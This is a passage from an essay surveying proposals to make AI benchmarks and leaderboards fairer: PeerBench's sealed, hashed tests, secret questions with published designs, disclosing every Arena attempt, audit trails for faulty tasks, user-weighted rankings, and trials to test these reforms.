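The main drawback is that nobody can repeat the contest, because once the answers are public, a later team can't show that its model has never seen them. The Kaggle researchers accept this and prefer robustness to reproducibility when the two conflict. That is a sensible choice for deciding who won, but it gives up some of the reproducibility that Donoho values in shared tests.

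Scores from different contests are also hard to compare. Suppose model A scores 70% in March and model B scores 74% in June. The organiser runs an older model in both contests, and it scores 50% in March and 56% in June. June's questions were apparently easier, and A beat the older model by 20 points while B beat it by 18. But with 500 questions in each contest, chance could easily produce that two-point difference, so the organiser still couldn't tell which model was better.

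Machine translation researchers have held live contests at their annual conference since 2006, with new languages and subjects every year, according to *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024). A live contest for general-purpose models would need an organiser that all the companies trusted. Kaggle has the experience, but its owner, Google, would be one of the competitors.

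### Exams under supervision

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, ask why AI models face weaker safeguards than students, whose entrance exams have secret questions and supervisors. They want every model to take its tests in the same sealed computing environment, with a record of everything it reads and writes. Their prototype, PeerBench, works as follows:

1. A contributor writes a test and a program to score it, and files a hash, a short code calculated from both. Any later change to the test would produce a different code.
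2. Each registered model answers the test once.
3. At least three reviewers rate the quality of the test from −1 to 2, after seeing a small part of it.
4. The platform gives the test a weight, which determines how much it counts towards a model's score.
5. The platform later retires the test and publishes it with the models' answers and the reviews. Anyone can then check it against the hash, and it never counts towards a new score.

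If q is the reviewers' average rating and ρ is the contributor's reputation score, the weight is

max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 · min(2, ρ/100))

A test rated 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 gets a weight of 1.35. A test rated −1 always gets zero, because reputation can add at most 0.6.

The design protects against leaked questions and against contributors who change a test after seeing the results. A contributor could still share the questions with a friendly company, and the hash wouldn't reveal it. Wohnig and colleagues expect to catch such collusion when a model does unusually well on one contributor's tests, but this could also happen without collusion if the contributor specialised in the model's best subject.

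The review system also gives a reviewer who alone notices a serious fault a reason to keep quiet. Reviewers can see one another's ratings, and they gain reputation when their own ratings match the consensus.

The PeerBench prototype is not yet a sealed exam, because developers connect their models to it over the internet. A company therefore receives the questions and could have a different model answer them. PeerBench also tests new models on request, using questions it may already have given to an earlier model from the same company. Wohnig and colleagues recognise that the fairest method would be to write the questions before any of the models came out, test all the models at once and then discard the questions. But this would need a constant supply of good questions, and developers would have to wait for the next exam.

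They suggest that NIST or MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, could host the exams, funded by submission fees and public money. Old questions would remain available for practice. They also point to credit-rating agencies such as Moody's as a model of credible oversight, but the comparison is awkward because companies pay the agencies that rate their debt.

### What to keep secret

Public benchmark questions leak into training data, while outsiders have to take hidden questions on trust. To address both problems, Truong and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. The content is the test material, including the questions and answers. The design is the explanation of what the test should measure, with evidence that it does so.

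The SAT, an American university entrance exam, has secret questions, but its organisers publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's tests of face recognition also use secret pictures and published procedures. Stanford publishes nearly everything about its HELM benchmark, which makes it easy to check but also to train on. Scale AI hides the questions in its SEAL benchmark and reveals less about its design.

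A test is harder to keep secret from AI companies than from students. A student can remember only a few questions, but a company that runs its own model receives the whole test whenever an evaluator gives it to the model. The largest companies may already have seen a test that is still hidden from the public and new competitors. To prevent this, an evaluator can retire each question after one use or run the model on computers its developer can't monitor. Running the model independently is easy if its weights are open, but the owner of a closed model would have to hand over a protected copy.

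Truong and colleagues are less clear about scoring. They want to hide the scoring rule and the formula for combining results, which they count as content, but they also say that trust requires public scoring criteria. One economic argument for hiding the formula is that developers who know mathematics counts for 90% of the total and writing for 10% will work mainly on mathematics. If the organiser might use either those weights or the reverse, a cautious developer will work on both.

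But an organiser with a secret formula could also wait to see the results and then choose weights that favoured a customer. Filing a hash of the weights before the test and publishing the weights with the results would help here too. The questions could similarly be published when the test was retired, so outsiders would have to trust the organiser only until then. However, a company gets most of its publicity at launch, when nobody outside could yet check the score.

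### Every attempt on the record

Secret questions would not stop a company from testing many private versions of a model and publishing the luckiest score. Singh and colleagues propose that Arena permanently publish the score of every version it tests. They also propose limiting how many versions a developer can test before a launch. The limit would apply to the whole company, so that it couldn't test more versions by submitting models of different sizes.

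Limiting the number of versions tested reduces the advantage of luck but does not remove it. If luck adds about 20 points to the best of 27 equally good versions, it still adds about 8.5 to the best of three. Publishing every score lets readers judge how much of the remaining advantage is luck. If the 27 scores differed by no more than chance would produce, the winner was probably just lucky.

This would reduce developers' privacy, since rivals could see how many versions they had tried and how badly some had done. A company might respond by recruiting its own voters to choose a version before submitting it to Arena. That would matter less than choosing by Arena score, because luck in the company's own test would not carry over to Arena's votes.

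The same reasoning suggests a less burdensome rule. Arena could let companies test privately as much as they liked, then calculate the public rating only from votes cast after the company had chosen its version. The luck that helped a version win in private testing would not affect those votes. Arena's "preliminary" label is already a step towards this.

Full disclosure could do harm on a test with fixed answers. An organiser who immediately published every score would reveal the small gains that Blum and Hardt's Ladder hides. The organiser could instead publish the full record after retiring the questions.

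### No leaderboard without an audit trail

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" to address faulty and leaked questions. Anyone who publishes a score would have to say how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what they did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some questions were more reliable than the rest, the publisher would also report a score on those alone.

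The second score could change the winner. Suppose reviewers find that 82 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, and two models have these results:

| Tasks passed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 400 (80.0%) | 395 (79.0%) |
| The 82 faulty tasks | 30 | 10 |
| The other 418 | 370 (88.5%) | 385 (92.1%) |

A leads on the full benchmark because it passed more of the faulty tasks, perhaps by reproducing the original fixes from its training data, but B is better on the rest. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the real models because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks were faulty.

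Audits take a lot of work, and OpenAI's audit of just 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks required at least 828 reviews. Companies have so far adopted only a small part of the idea. OpenAI put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score to warn of possible memorisation, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, but both still advertised the scores. OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, without describing the test or giving any rival's score. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to internal tests.

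Many leaderboards lack even basic records. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,045 leaderboards and found that about 62% included results from tests that somebody else had run. Most of these were on Papers With Code, and elsewhere the share was about 17%. The paper also found tables with missing test settings, and one with hundreds of impossible scores of −1. With an audit trail, readers could at least see who had run each test and under what conditions.

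### Letting users set the weights

All of these rules could produce an honest ranking that still didn't suit a particular user. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people make their own ranking from Chatbot Arena's votes. They sorted the questions into 400 narrow topics and grouped these into 53 broader ones. A user chooses the relevant topics, gives some of them extra weight and reads sample questions to check that they fit. The tool then ranks the models again.

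The choice of topics can greatly affect a model's ranking. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

Jung and colleagues asked ten people, most of whom worked with AI professionally, to choose a model for a specific job. One participant who had thought Claude Opus was the best model found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen topics. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate because it rested on too few votes. The participants seem to have used the tool thoughtfully, but the study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the models they chose did the job better. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases.

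New weights can't correct mistaken votes. When one answer to a mathematical question was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. A teacher who gave mathematics extra weight would also give those mistakes extra weight. Narrow topics also have fewer votes, so their rankings are less certain. A company could search the 53 groups for one in which its model happened to come first.

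Arena has adopted a simpler version of the idea. Zhao and colleagues counted more than 20 ready-made filters on its site in October 2024, for categories such as coding and French. A filter shows users a different ranking but doesn't let them combine several needs according to their own priorities.

### A profession of test makers

Saxon and colleagues go further and propose that specialists build tests around users' needs. They point out that early scientists made their own microscopes, but specialists took over as the instruments became more complicated. AI researchers still build most of their own tests. Academics gain citations from a popular benchmark, and companies want to show that their latest product is the best, so neither group has much reason to find out whether a model will work for a particular customer.

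The proposed new profession, called model metrology, would make tests that each cover a specific job with clear limits, generate new cases every time and are easy for customers to run on their own systems.

Their example is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline did not offer. A Canadian court made the airline pay. To test such a chatbot, airline staff would list the rules it must follow, and another AI model would play difficult customers, such as a panicked traveller or someone trying to trick it into giving a discount. A program would then check whether the chatbot had broken a rule. This would be simple if the chatbot had to enter each discount in a form, but harder if it made a vague promise in conversation, because another AI model might have to interpret the words and could make mistakes.

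This proposal addresses construct validity more directly than the others, since a test of airline customer service need not be presented as a measure of reasoning. It also changes who pays, as Saxon and colleagues expect businesses to hire these specialists the way they now hire experts to find weaknesses in their computer systems by attacking them. A buyer usually wants to know a model's faults before relying on it, whereas a developer may prefer not to disclose them.

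A thousand businesses with a thousand private tests would have no shared ranking, so researchers would find it harder to see which methods were improving, and small developers would lose a public place to prove themselves. The translation conference partly addresses this by keeping a shared contest while also holding contests between methods of scoring translations. Elsewhere, the profession of testing models barely exists. Saxon and colleagues admit that automatically generated tests have mostly covered toy problems, and that even new cases can become predictable if nobody updates the program that writes them.

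### Who chooses the goal

Orr and Kang's comparison with sport helps explain why some critics find such reforms insufficient. A better referee makes a basketball game fairer, but players still win by scoring baskets. Likewise, a sealed mathematics exam may show which model is best at mathematics without giving anyone a reason to work on something else.

Branford and Kraft add that researchers who dislike a popular benchmark often have to build a rival one, and must still address the original to get noticed. Even with fairer scoring, speakers of a neglected language would still have no say in what counts as a good answer.

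Reformers can reply that some of their proposals let users choose the goals. Jung and colleagues let users decide which questions matter, and Saxon and colleagues want experts in each field to write the rules. This is a good answer to the complaint that a few laboratories set everyone's targets, but it does less for people who don't buy or build AI systems. In the airline example, the company writes the rules, and a passenger who wants honest advice about refunds has no say. Under Jung and colleagues' proposal, users can also choose only among questions that Arena's visitors have asked.

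Somebody has to choose the goal of any shared test, and without shared tests, more decisions would fall to funders and reviewers, who have goals of their own. The need to choose a goal is therefore little reason to reject fairer scoring, but it is a reason to ask who may propose a contest, who writes its scoring rule and whether the people affected can change that rule.

### Trials of the reforms

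An organiser could test the value of keeping questions secret by writing 2,000 questions, publishing a randomly chosen half online and keeping the rest sealed. Two years later, the organiser would test all the leading models once on both halves. Because the split was random, a model that did much better on the public half had probably gained from its publication. Models trained before the questions went online should show no such gap. With 1,000 questions in each half and scores of about 80%, the test would have a good chance of detecting a five-point gain in a single model.

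If every model gained equally from having seen the public test questions, keeping questions secret would make the scores more accurate without changing the winner, and might not be worth the effort to someone who only wanted a ranking. If the models ranked differently on the public and secret halves of the test, the organiser could check which ranking better predicted success on new work.

Arena could test the rule about new votes on real launches. For a random half of them, it would calculate the launch rating only from votes cast after the company had picked its version, while for the rest it would count earlier votes too. Arena would then compare each launch rating with the model's rating from its next 30,000 votes. If private selection added about 10 points and the other errors had a standard deviation of 12, about 23 launches in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

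Testing whether contests can serve other people's goals would take longer. A funder could choose 20 languages that have few benchmarks and randomly select ten whose speakers would write the questions and the scoring rule. The other ten would get translated tests, with the same prize money. After two years, speakers who had not worked on either kind of test would write their own questions and use them to compare old and new models, without knowing which was which. If models improved more in the first ten languages, reformers could say that a contest can serve goals its usual organisers did not choose. If companies ignored both sets of contests, Branford and Kraft would have evidence that a fair test does little for people whose goals companies have no reason to pursue.
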